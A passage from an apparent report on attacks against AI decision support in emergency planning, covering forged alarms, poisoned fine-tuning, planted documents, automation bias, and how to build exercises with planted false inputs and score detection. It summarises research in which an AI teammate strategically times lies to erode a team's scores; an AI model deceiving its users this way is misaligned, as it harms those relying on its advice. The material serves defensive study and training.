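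Reversible first steps reduce the harm from waiting. Suppose the true harm from delay is 200, with the other numbers unchanged. The right side of the rule is then 60 and the left side is 56, so the duty officer should act at once. If loading the coaches during the phone call halves the harm from delay, the right side falls to 30. Even if loading them adds 5 to the harm, checking is clearly better. But early steps can have their own consequences. Coaches waiting at one village can't serve another, and a rival state could mistake aircraft taking off for preparations to attack.

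Jiang and Tang propose "pressure isolation", which separates an agent's decisions from the signals that put it under pressure. For the flood assistant, software could pass on a warning's source, location and readings but remove phrases such as "every minute counts". But the expected time of failure creates the pressure and is also the most important fact in a true warning. A simpler safeguard would be to run the ranking with and without the warning and show both results. If one message moves the sports hall to the top, the duty officer knows which message to check first.

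Alarms are authenticated with the same digital signatures as a protected river gauge. If the signed message includes the time of issue, an attacker can't pass off last year's genuine alarm as new. But signatures would not have stopped any of the three historical alarms, because two came from genuine warning systems and the third from an authorised employee. Residents' warnings would still arrive unsigned, so the cell would need someone free to phone back.

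## Do people notice when the advice is corrupted?

Organisations that use AI decision support generally rely on a person to review its recommendations. In the flood cell that person is the duty officer, and someone will phone back about a warning only if it looks doubtful. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that corrupt data can pass directly into a decision even when a human is formally in control. How often a reviewer stops it depends on what the reviewer has to work with.

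### What a reviewer needs

If an attacker has falsely listed a school as closed, a reviewer needs a source the attacker hasn't touched, such as the school's caretaker, because rereading the assistant's summary can't expose the error. Checking with that source takes time, and a false deadline can make the reviewer think there isn't enough.

Knowing a system's usual errors helps a reviewer decide what to check. Staff whose assistant keeps confusing two villages with similar names soon learn to check the names. But an error planted by an attacker needn't resemble the usual ones, so this knowledge protects better against malfunctions than against attacks. Planners also gain this knowledge slowly, because outcomes seldom show whether the advice was sound. Pfaff observes that in such cases trust rests almost entirely on how well the advice fits the user's experience, which can reinforce existing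 biases. If the planning cell already expects the bridge road to close in heavy rain, a forged report of its closure will seem plausible.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in Patriot missiles' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. An established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the errors more dangerous. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that relies on AI recommendations. That person would have a personal reason to object, but may still hesitate to do so if they are also accountable for delays.

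AI advice can discourage people from admitting doubt, and a duty officer who won't say "I don't know" is unlikely to ask for a check. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people became less willing to admit doubt even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the experiments didn't test the effect of an assistant that is usually right.

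### Why corrupted advice looks normal

Spelling mistakes, odd formatting and hesitant wording used to give readers some warning of a bad report. A language model removes most of these signs, because it writes as well from a forged notice as from a genuine one. On the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake reached commanders in the standard format of an intelligence report.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models use the same voice across very different subjects, so users without their own checking procedures have little way to judge the advice. The flood assistant might sound as sure about the school, where it has one web page, as it does about the river, where it has a dozen gauges.

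There is little direct evidence that fluency itself causes over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Related research supports the concern. Allred and colleagues report that people judge repeated statements to be truer and give more weight to sources they consider credible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned very little.

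Follow-up questions may help expose a model trained to deceive, because it has to keep its false answers consistent. Vaugrante et al. (2026) tested deception over several turns of conversation in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, with mixed results. But a sound model that has read a forged notice only has to repeat the notice's false claim, so its answers can stay consistent for as long as the duty officer keeps asking.

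### A hostile assistant in a team quiz

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, gave 25 teams of three university students an AI assistant that turned against them. Each team played 25 rounds of trivia. The students first answered a question alone and rated their confidence. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and each divided points among the four team members according to whom they trusted. At the end of the round they learned the correct answer and their score:

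> score = the sum of A(i, j) × p(j) over every student i and every team member j

A(i, j) is the number of points student i gave to member j, and p(j) is 1 if that member was right and 0 if not. A team therefore did well by working out whom to believe. In one early round, a student leaned towards Hertfordshire over Berkshire "only because AI" had chosen it.

For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered honestly and was right 75 percent of the time. The students appear to have been right about 42 percent of the time in those rounds, so relying on the assistant was sensible. From round 11, the assistant predicted how each answer would affect the team's trust before deciding whether to lie.

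With 12 of the teams, it made this prediction using a formula from psychology:

> trust follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + w × successes and 1 + v × failures

Successes and failures are the assistant's right and wrong answers so far, and w and v measure how strongly people react to each. Average trust is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. After eight right answers and two wrong ones, average trust is 0.75 if w and v are both 1, but only 0.56 if v is 3. When people react that strongly to mistakes, an attacker has to save its lies for the rounds where they do the most damage.

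With the other 13 teams, the assistant used a small neural network that predicted the points from everyone's recent accuracy. It looked five rounds ahead and chose the answer, true or false, that it predicted would harm the team more. In both versions, when the assistant lied, it agreed with the most accurate student so far if that student was wrong in that round, so the false answer also had a respected teammate's support.

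Average scores fell under both attacks. The fall was statistically clear for the neural network (p < 0.01, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it) but not for the psychological formula (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues show the loss in graphs and don't state it as a percentage, so the experiment is better evidence that the attack did harm than of how much harm it did. The experiment also had no comparison group whose assistant began making mistakes at random. Any assistant that became less accurate would have caused some of the loss, so the main sign that the timing of the bad advice mattered is the stronger result for the neural network.

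The students became suspicious of the assistant and gave its answers fewer points as its failures mounted, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came only after significant harm. The teams also never learned to favour their best human player or discount their worst one, so they had no good substitute for the assistant.

The researchers then replayed the games for four language models, giving each the players' records, answers and chat but not the trivia questions. DeepSeek-R1 divided the points slightly better than the students had, and GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse. The attack significantly lowered all four models' scores, even though their instructions said that a teammate might be malicious. Scores fell most for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason step by step, mainly because they had done best before the attack. These models are now old,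 so their ranking matters less than the fact that the warning didn't help them.

A quiz like this can show how quickly a small group changes its mind about an assistant that used to be reliable, but it is a much weaker guide to how well a planning staff would catch a false claim. The students had to judge whom to trust, whereas a road specialist can check a camera or call the police. However, the students learned the right answer within minutes, and a planning staff may never learn it. Musaffar and colleagues consider their attack largely ineffective in real settings because it needs accurate information on who was right. The attacker also controlled every answer the assistant gave, which takes far more access than planting one false notice.

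### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A staff that ignored its AI altogether would avoid corrupted advice but lose the good advice too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the paper, the crew rejected the correct identification under extreme stress. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the counterpart of automation bias.

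In the earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged in ten rounds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of the time for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Trust in AI advice therefore seems to rise with a little knowledge and then fall as people learn more. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the switching rates measure how much the AI influenced people, not how often they made mistakes.

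Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the first survey. When the AI was wrong and people could check the aircraft against a guide, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for skill at the task and knowledge of AI. Military education may explain the gap, but the cadets also differed in other ways and took the test three years after the others.

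The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the count includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the cadets were as averse to good advice as everyone else.

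Current chatbots can have a much stronger influence. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant. People accepted the assistant's wrong answers 80 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Payment and feedback didn't eliminate the problem. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who enjoy thinking hard, or are good at unfamiliar problems, rejected the faulty advice more often.

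Two differences probably account for much of the gap between 80 percent and 8 percent. The cadets had committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and they could check three visible features of the aircraft against the guide. Someone with a chatbot open can ask it before thinking, and checking its answer to a puzzle may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

Professional skill reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

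| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers still got more than half of these images wrong, though they could do the task well without misleading advice. This experiment is closer to an attack than most of its kind because the advice was reliable at first, much as a backdoored model behaves normally until triggered.

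Doctors trained in AI can fail in the same way. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70 percent did. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. The training wasn't enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

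Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes which doctors had the chatbot's help. The notes should have differed if doctors had been copying its assessments. But the comparison tested only for copying, and doctors who write their own notes could still miss a planted error.

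Reviewers who are more suspicious of corrupted advice may also reject more sound advice. Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 1,000 recommendations are corrupted. A trusting reviewer accepts eight of the ten and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound ones. A suspicious reviewer accepts only two but rejects 40 percent of the sound ones. Suspicion prevents six bad decisions but discards about 346 more good recommendations, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a corrupted recommendation does at least 58 times as much harm as losing a sound one. That might be true of an order to evacuate people to a flooded sports hall, but it probably isn't true of a suggestion about where to park the coaches.

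### Explanations, warnings and confidence displays

Explanations help when they make the advice easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the advice was easier than solving the problem alone, and other research in which explanations increased over-reliance. A duty officer can check "The school is closed, according to a notice posted today" with one phone call, whereas "The hill road has the lowest combined risk" sounds like a reason but gives the officer no easy way to check it.

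General warnings do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. However, Allred and colleagues report that warning people about possible falsehoods reduces the effect of repetition on belief. A warning may work better when attached to a particular claim, as in a provenance display.

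Telling people how reliable a system is can improve their judgement. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds after advice from a source described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when the source was described as still in testing. The other group barely distinguished between the two sources. The cadets' response was reasonable, but a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests, and the most careful users would then give its advice more weight.

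An assistant's good record creates the same difficulty. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If an assistant has been right for two years, its users are therefore less watchful when an attacker corrupts its advice.

Confidence displays can also mislead. Decentrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a display for physicians that combines the chatbot's general accuracy with a colour for each case. Such colours help if the system tends to have low confidence when it is wrong. If an attacker plants a dozen matching articles about the school, the system may be wrong and still show green.

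### When the reviewer checks the same source

Suppose the water specialist doubts the assistant's claim that the valley road is flooding and checks the county's gauge display. The display shows 30 centimetres of water because it uses the same spoofed gauge as the assistant. The log now records that a human confirmed the reading, although the cell has no more evidence than before.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let s be the chance that the reviewer's source carries the same corruption, and m the share of corrupted advice that the reviewer misses when using a clean source. If a reviewer always accepts advice that matches the source, then

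> share of corrupted advice that gets through = s + (1 − s) × m

If a reviewer misses 20 percent of corrupted advice when checking it against a completely separate source (m = 0.2), then 20 percent gets through. If half of the reviewer's checks lead back to the corrupted source (s = 0.5), the share rises to 60 percent. Training that halves m lowers this to 55 percent, while cutting s to 0.1 without any extra training lowers it to 28 percent. Training reviewers is therefore a poor investment until the organisation knows where their information comes from.

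Separate data doesn't make the reviewer's judgement fully independent. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against human-AI teams, criticises earlier research for assuming that people decide independently of the AI's earlier predictions. People interpret new evidence in light of what the system has told them. A specialist who has just read that the road is flooding may see water in a dark, blurred camera image that would otherwise look like wet tarmac.

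### Practices for the team

People can counter that influence by recording their own judgement before anyone sees the advice. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. Swaroop and colleagues found the same under time pressure. In the flood cell, each specialist could write down a preferred road and shelter before the assistant's ranking appears. This takes perhaps a minute, but it works only if the specialists have evidence of their own. A team that has publicly committed itself may also become slower to accept good advice, so the specialists should compare their choices with the assistant's ranking rather than defend them.

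Writing the answers separately also helps bring out information that only one member has. Allred and colleagues cite evidence that groups make worse decisions when their discussions draw on a biased sample of what members know. If only the road specialist has heard from a bus driver that the bridge is open, a written note makes it harder for the group to overlook that fact.

None of these experiments tested an assigned challenger, someone whose job is to argue that the advice is wrong, so the case for one rests on related findings. Kahn and colleagues note that people tend to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. Overruling a machine may feel more like an action than accepting its advice, and making it someone's duty to object could reduce the resulting discomfort. However, people will soon stop listening to a challenger who objects to everything, and one who reads the same display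 as everyone else can argue only about interpretation. In the cell, the challenger could have the single fixed task of finding the origin of the claim that changed the ranking most.

A second AI system can check the first if it uses different data, such as road cameras instead of gauges. The language models in *Learning to Lie* were as vulnerable as the students because they were given the same record of a once-reliable assistant. A follow-up paper, *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), examines the use of language models to detect hostile assistants in such teams.

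When the two systems disagree, the cell knows to look more closely but not which one is right. They will also sometimes disagree when there is no attack. Two systems that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, will disagree 18 percent of the time, or six or seven times over a six-hour night with an update every ten minutes. As with provenance checks, the cell could investigate only the disagreements that change the recommended road or shelter.

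Staff can more easily refuse an AI assistant's advice if they have rehearsed working without it. A duty officer who knows that the assistant may be corrupted but has no other way to assign coaches will probably keep using it. The cell could keep a paper map, a list of phone numbers and a simple default, such as sending everyone along the valley road to the school until someone has seen water on the road. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI may erode the skills such a plan depends on, so the staff have to practise it.

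Turning off the assistant doesn't make people forget what they have already read. Allred and colleagues describe the continued influence effect, in which false information shapes later judgements even after a correction. A cell that goes back to its paper map should therefore write down which claims it has withdrawn and rebuild the ranking from sources it has checked itself. It should also be able to switch off a single feed, because losing the whole assistant on the night of a flood may be what the attacker wants.

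## How to build an exercise with planted false inputs

The flood cell can practise dropping a feed or returning to its paper map only if something is wrong with the assistant's advice, so the exercise organisers have to corrupt some inputs themselves. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes official guidance on exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which covers the work from the first planning meeting to the final report. FEMA reviews the guidance at least every six years, and a Federal Register notice from June, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), invited comments on the programme's documentation. Several of the 2020 rules need adapting when the organisers plan to mislead the players.

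### Four formats

A tabletop exercise can show whether the cell has rules for handling a suspicious input, such as who may switch off a feed. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing an AI-enabled crisis. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. But a tabletop is a poor test of detection, because a facilitator who reads out a forged notice draws everyone's attention to it. In a real operation, the notice would arrive among hundreds of other items.

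In a functional exercise, staff work at their desks in real time while controllers imitate the outside world. Usually nobody moves any vehicles or residents. If the staff use a copy of the real assistant, the organisers can follow a false item from the library to the evacuation order. But the supplier has to provide the copy, and each run takes up the whole cell and at least as many controllers.

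A free-play wargame adds a live opponent who chooses the attack and can change it during play. If the planning cell calls the school's caretaker, the opponent can jam the line or switch to a different lie, so this format is the most likely to reveal attacks that the designers missed. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) describes a US Army test-bed in which teams of human and AI agents play against each other. The test-bed leaves out terrain details to concentrate on complex decisions, and its sample scenarios include deception and intercepted communications. Free play makes results hard to compare, because a team that scores better in its second game may have faced a weaker opponent.

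In a controlled experiment, researchers give many teams the same problem and randomly vary one condition, such as whether members write down their own choice before they see the assistant's. This is the most reliable way to find out whether a particular measure improves results. It requires so many teams that researchers often recruit students and simplify the task, as in the trivia game with a hostile assistant.

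| Format | What it tests best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Rules, roles and gaps in the plan | Draws attention to the false input |
| Functional exercise on a copy of the system | The path from a false input to a decision | Expensive, so there are few runs |
| Free-play wargame | Adaptation to an opponent who also adapts | Every game is different |
| Controlled experiment | Whether one measure causes an improvement | Needs many teams and usually a simpler task |

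FEMA recommends a series of exercises that grow more complex. The county could use a tabletop exercise to decide who has the authority to switch off a feed, then a functional exercise to test whether anyone does so in time. The design steps below are for a functional exercise, but most also apply to the other formats.

### The decision, the attacker and the right answer

The organisers first choose the decision they want to test. FEMA builds each target from a task, a scale and a deadline. For the flood cell, the task is to choose an open road and a shelter that will stay dry, the scale is 3,600 residents, and the deadline is 90 minutes after the run begins. Evaluators can time and count results against a target like this, which they couldn't do with an aim such as "see how the cell copes with disinformation".

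The false inputs also have to affect that decision. Sokk (2025) interviewed five experts for a master's thesis, *Disinformation as a Scenario Element in Cyber Exercises*, and found that disinformation had only a modest effect on large exercises, mainly because it was weakly connected to their objectives and scoring. Teams assigned people to the technical tasks that earned points and neglected the communication roles that dealt with false stories.

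The next step is to write a threat model, a short statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In most of the flood runs, the attacker wants residents sent to the low-lying sports hall. The attacker can publish on a local news site, run forty accounts and text the duty officer, but can't forge signed gauge readings or answer the caretaker's phone. Without such limits, controllers may be tempted to block every check the players try. At least one source the cell can reach has to stay accurate. If every source gave the same false information, nobody could detect it, and controllers would learn nothing about the staff from the failure.

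The organisers then need an agreed answer. Three experts from outside the cell, perhaps a hydrologist, a road engineer and a retired duty officer, could each study the true information and rank the options before discussing them. They should judge each option by what the cell could have known when it had to decide, not by how the night turned out. Planning problems often have several defensible answers, so the experts might call the valley road to the school sound, the bridge road to the school acceptable, and any route to the sports hall unsound. If they can't agree on which options are unsound, the organisers should change the scenario.

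FEMA calls the scenario details that must stay consistent the "ground truth," and its guidance lists the ground-truth document among those for all participants. In an exercise with false inputs, only the control cell should have that document.

### Injects and the people who release them

Controllers work from a timeline that FEMA calls a master scenario events list. Each entry gives the time, the sender, the recipient, the message, the expected response and the objective it serves. Some entries are injects, and others are actions that the players should take without being asked. A contingency inject is a prompt that controllers release only if the players don't take an expected action.

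For false inputs, the list needs extra columns that record whether each item is true, which source would expose it if it is false, and how the organisers will remove it afterwards. Controllers should also test each false item on the copy of the assistant before the exercise. If the assistant never retrieves a planted notice, the run can't show whether people would have spotted its effect.

Sokk reports that about 70 percent of the disinformation content in the exercises was scripted, while the rest depended on what participants did. Improvised items make an exercise more realistic, but they require more staff and can make scoring inconsistent. When the aim is to measure performance, the organisers should script every scored item and let controllers improvise only their replies to the players' questions.

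Those replies need preparation too. In the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Exercise Plan* (2020), an official template, simulators play outsiders by following instructions in the events list. The person who plays the caretaker needs a page of facts, such as that the school is open, the heating is on, and the caretaker knows nothing about the levee. If the simulator sounds amused by a question about asbestos, players can guess the answer from the tone.

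FEMA's guidance allows one person to serve as both controller and evaluator when staff are short, and evaluators normally receive the events list. Both practices could bias the results, because an evaluator who knows the notice is false may interpret a player's vague remark as a detection. Evaluators should therefore get a list that mixes true and false items without labels. Sokk describes cases in which the same person asked the questions and scored the answers, without the teams knowing.

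### Logs, stopping rules and debrief

Evaluators need a log that shows where a false item was stopped, or how far it got. Software can record when the item reached the assistant and when it changed the ranking, and evaluators can record when someone questioned it and when the order changed. Both should use the same clock. If the ranking changed but nobody questioned it, the problem lies with review, whereas if the road specialist questioned it and the duty officer never heard, the problem is communication. Each member should also write down a preferred road and shelter before seeing the ranking, so that evaluators can tell whether the assistant changed anyone's mind.

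FEMA tells organisers to plan how they will halt, postpone or cancel an exercise if a real incident interferes. The flood cell's rules could require play to stop immediately if the weather service issues a real flood warning, if a false item appears in a live system, or if a player tries to alert the public. Anyone in either room should be able to stop play with an agreed phrase that does not appear in any of the injects.

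After play, FEMA recommends a "hotwash", in which players discuss what went well and badly, and a separate debrief for controllers and evaluators. An after-action report follows, listing corrective actions with owners and deadlines. An action such as "The shelter specialist adds the caretaker's number to the flood plan by 1 March and tests it" is specific enough to check later, while "Improve verification" is too vague.

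If an exercise has several runs, the organisers should reveal the lies only after the last one, because revealing them earlier would teach the players what to look for in later runs. The organisers can collect short forms after each run and hold the hotwash (the group debrief) at the end. The players should then receive a list of every false claim with the true fact beside it. Otherwise, a false claim about the school could make the shelter specialist hesitate to use it in the next real flood.

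### Eight nights in the flood cell

A full exercise for the flood cell has eight runs, each set on a different night. Every run begins four and a half hours before water reaches the valley road. The evacuation takes three hours, so the cell has 90 minutes to decide. Play then continues for up to another 30 minutes so that the cell can correct a bad order. The clock runs at normal speed, because speeding it up would put the players under time pressure even on the nights without a false deadline. At two hours each, the runs fit into four days.

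| Night | Main event | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | No false items | The cell's normal performance |
| Genuine emergency | The levee really is failing | Whether the cell acts in time |
| Genuine agreement | Forty residents have each seen the closed bridge | Whether it accepts real corroboration |
| Poisoned training data | The assistant ranks the valley road last for no current reason | Whether anyone asks for the evidence |
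| Planted document | A news page claims that the school is closed | Whether anyone calls the school |
| Faked consensus | One operator posts forty reports of a closed bridge | Whether the cell looks for the original source |
| False urgency | A forged message warns that the levee is failing | Whether the cell protects time for a check |
| Combined attack | A planted document, fake posts and a forged warning | Whether its checks hold up together |

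The genuine emergency and the forged levee warning begin with the same words, and the true and fake bridge reports also look alike at first, so a cell can tell them apart only by checking. A cell that distrusts every alarm would handle the forged warning well but do badly on the night the levee fails. Sokk's interviews include an example of such distrust, in which a team dismissed a report on the official display that its energy systems were completely down as "fake news".

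Each night also includes two true but surprising items that should change the ranking, such as a fallen tree across the hill road. On the nights of the genuine emergency and the genuine agreement, that event counts as one of the two. Each single attack adds one false item and the combined attack adds three, so the cell faces 7 false items and 16 true ones over the eight nights. Forty posts from one operator count as one item.

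True and false items should arrive in the same formats. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a review of many experiments, found that people were more sceptical of headlines shown with an image or in a social media format than of plain-text headlines. If organisers sent every false item as a social media post and every true one as an official message, they could mistake participants' distrust of social media for skill at detecting false information.

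The poisoned assistant takes the most preparation. The supplier can fine-tune a separate copy on altered records in which the valley road always flooded early. This tests only poisoning during fine-tuning. *AI Integrity* (2026), which calls for government-led attack exercises at leading AI companies, expresses uncertainty about how to stage an attack on pretraining data. More easily, a controller can change the ranking by hand. That tests whether people notice the bad advice, but not whether the poisoning would have worked.

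The organisers draw the order of the nights at random and don't tell the players what it is. They also change the place names, the weather and the best route, so that "choose the school" isn't always the right answer. Players will probably become warier after the first attack they discover, so if several counties take part, each should get a different order.

This is the list for the combined attack, with 21:30 as the last safe time to order the evacuation:

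| Time | Entry and channel | Content | Status | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:50 | Inject, news page in the copied library | School closed until spring for asbestos removal | False | Call the caretaker before relying on it |
| 20:10 | Inject, road authority message | Fallen tree blocks the hill road | True | Drop the hill road |
| 20:20 | Inject, twelve posts by one operator | Parents mention the school's closure | False | Treat as one unconfirmed source |
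| 20:40 | Expected action, phone | The cell calls the caretaker | – | Learn that the school is open |
| 20:45 | Inject, police message | A crash leaves one lane open on the bridge road | True | Rank the bridge road lower |
| 20:55 | Inject, text to the duty officer | Levee will fail within forty minutes | False | Load the coaches while calling the inspector on the number in the flood plan |
| 21:10 | Contingency inject, phone | The sports hall's manager asks whether her building is safe tonight | True | Review the choice of shelter |

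Controllers release the last entry only if nobody has questioned the school's closure. Evaluators record any detection after its release as prompted and report it separately.

A county that can't spare four days could run just the quiet night, the genuine emergency and the forged warning. Sokk's interviewees thought small exercises could work without special software. One described putting the communications, legal and technical teams in different rooms. Organisers of a small exercise can pause play to discuss a problem, though they then have to discard that run's timings.

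### Measures

The organisers need one rule for deciding when the cell has flagged an item. Checking an item shouldn't count as a flag, because a surprising item deserves a check whether or not it is true. A better rule is to count an item as flagged if the cell has set it aside as unreliable by the time it gives its order. The measures are then:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of false items that the cell flags |
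| False-alarm rate | Share of true items that the cell flags |
| Time to detection | Minutes from an item's arrival until the cell flags it |
| Loss in decision quality | Score on a clean night minus score on an attacked night |
| Recovery time | Minutes from the flag until no order or ranking depends on the false item |
| Change in trust | Difference between ratings of each source before and after a run |

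Time to detection is misleading if it leaves out undetected items. Suppose the cell flags four false items after 4, 6, 9 and 15 minutes and misses the other three. The average for the four is 8.5 minutes, which looks fast. The median for all seven is 15 minutes if the missed items are ranked as the slowest.

To score decision quality, the control cell applies the order to the true conditions of that night and works out what percentage of residents would reach a dry shelter. The score also drops if the planning cell spends too long checking. If it detects every lie but gives its order 40 minutes after the last safe moment, about 800 of the 3,600 residents are still in the valley when the road floods, and the score falls from 100 to 78 percent. The organisers could add a run with the assistant switched off. If the planning cell does better without the assistant than with a corrupted one, it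 should switch the assistant off when it suspects corruption but can't find the source.

Recovery takes longer than detection because the cell also has to correct decisions based on the false claim. Suppose the cell flags the school notice at 20:50, after the shelter specialist has sent blankets to the sports hall. If the cell corrects the ranking by 20:55 but doesn't redirect the blankets until 21:20, the recovery time is 30 minutes.

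To measure trust, each member can rate the assistant and its main sources from 0 to 100 before and after each run. After the planted document, it would be sensible for the news site's rating to fall from 70 to 30 and the river gauges' rating to stay the same. A similar fall for every source would suggest blanket suspicion. Exercises can also measure trust through behaviour. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts how often people accept correct and incorrect advice, but only where their first choice differed from the AI's. Someone who had already chosen the bridge road shows no trust by agreeing with an assistant that recommends it.

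Scoring will also affect how people play. Sokk's interviewees said teams were more willing to experiment before organisers introduced points for communication. Afterwards, some denied obvious system failures and called them misinformation. If the organisers score the flood cell, they should base the score on how many residents reach safety, so that an official who dismisses a real levee failure loses points.

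### More suspicious but less discerning

A cell can detect every false input by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory accounts for this by separating sensitivity, which is how well people tell false items from true ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they call an item false. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI assistance usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and that these measures can hide a change in the criterion.

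The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (pronounced "d-prime"):

> d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution (the bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the middle. The value is 0 for a rate of 50 percent, negative for lower rates and positive for higher ones. A cell that flags true and false items at the same rate has a d' of 0, however many it flags.

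Suppose a group of cells goes through the exercise before and after a training course:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 70% |
| z of the detection rate | −0.25 | 0.52 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 38% |
| z of the false-alarm rate | −1.28 | −0.31 |
| d' | 1.03 | 0.83 |

After the course, the cells flag more items but are worse at telling false ones from true ones. They now reject 38 percent of true items, and their d' has fallen from 1.03. Reporting only the detection rate would hide this and make the course look successful. If the course had only made the cells readier to flag items, without changing their d', a detection rate of 70 percent would have come with about 31 percent false alarms.

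Training people to spot misinformation can also make them worse at recognising true information. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* cites experiments in which people primed to be suspicious got better at judging false messages and worse at judging true ones. The best-documented dispute concerns Bad News, an online game meant to help players recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found in all but two cases that the game made people readier to call news false without making them better at telling true from false. In one of the studies, with 198 people, the game's effect on readiness to call news false was 0.47 standard deviations. Its effect on the ability to tell true from false was 0.09, which could easily be chance. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reached a similar conclusion with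 new data.

The game's defenders disagree. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* reports that they combined 33 of their own experiments and concluded that this kind of training improves sensitivity. The largest study in the re-analysis, with more than 14,000 people, also found a gain in sensitivity, but the gain was less than half the size of the change in the criterion, and the study had no control group. Training may therefore help a little. Researchers could separate the change in sensitivity from the change in the criterion only because they had also tested people on true news.

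Rates based on only a few items need a correction. If the cell catches all seven false items, its detection rate is 100 percent and z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, a cell that flags 5 of the 7 false items and 4 of the 16 true ones has a detection rate of 5.5/8 (69 percent), a false-alarm rate of 4.5/17 (26 percent) and a d' of about 1.12.

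The best criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, and on how common false items are. In the flood exercise, true items outnumber false ones by about 2.3 to 1. If only 1 percent of items were false on real nights, the ratio would be 99 to 1, and with the harms unchanged, the cell should require evidence about 43 times stronger before rejecting an item. Players who adapt sensibly to the exercise may therefore be far too suspicious at work. In theory, d' doesn't depend on this ratio, which makes it safer than the detection rate for comparing exercises.

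### How many teams it takes

The table above needs many cells behind it, because a single cell might improve by luck. Suppose an agency randomly assigns some cells to a course and leaves others untrained, then counts how many cells in each group detect the same planted document. The number of cells needed in each group is approximately

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

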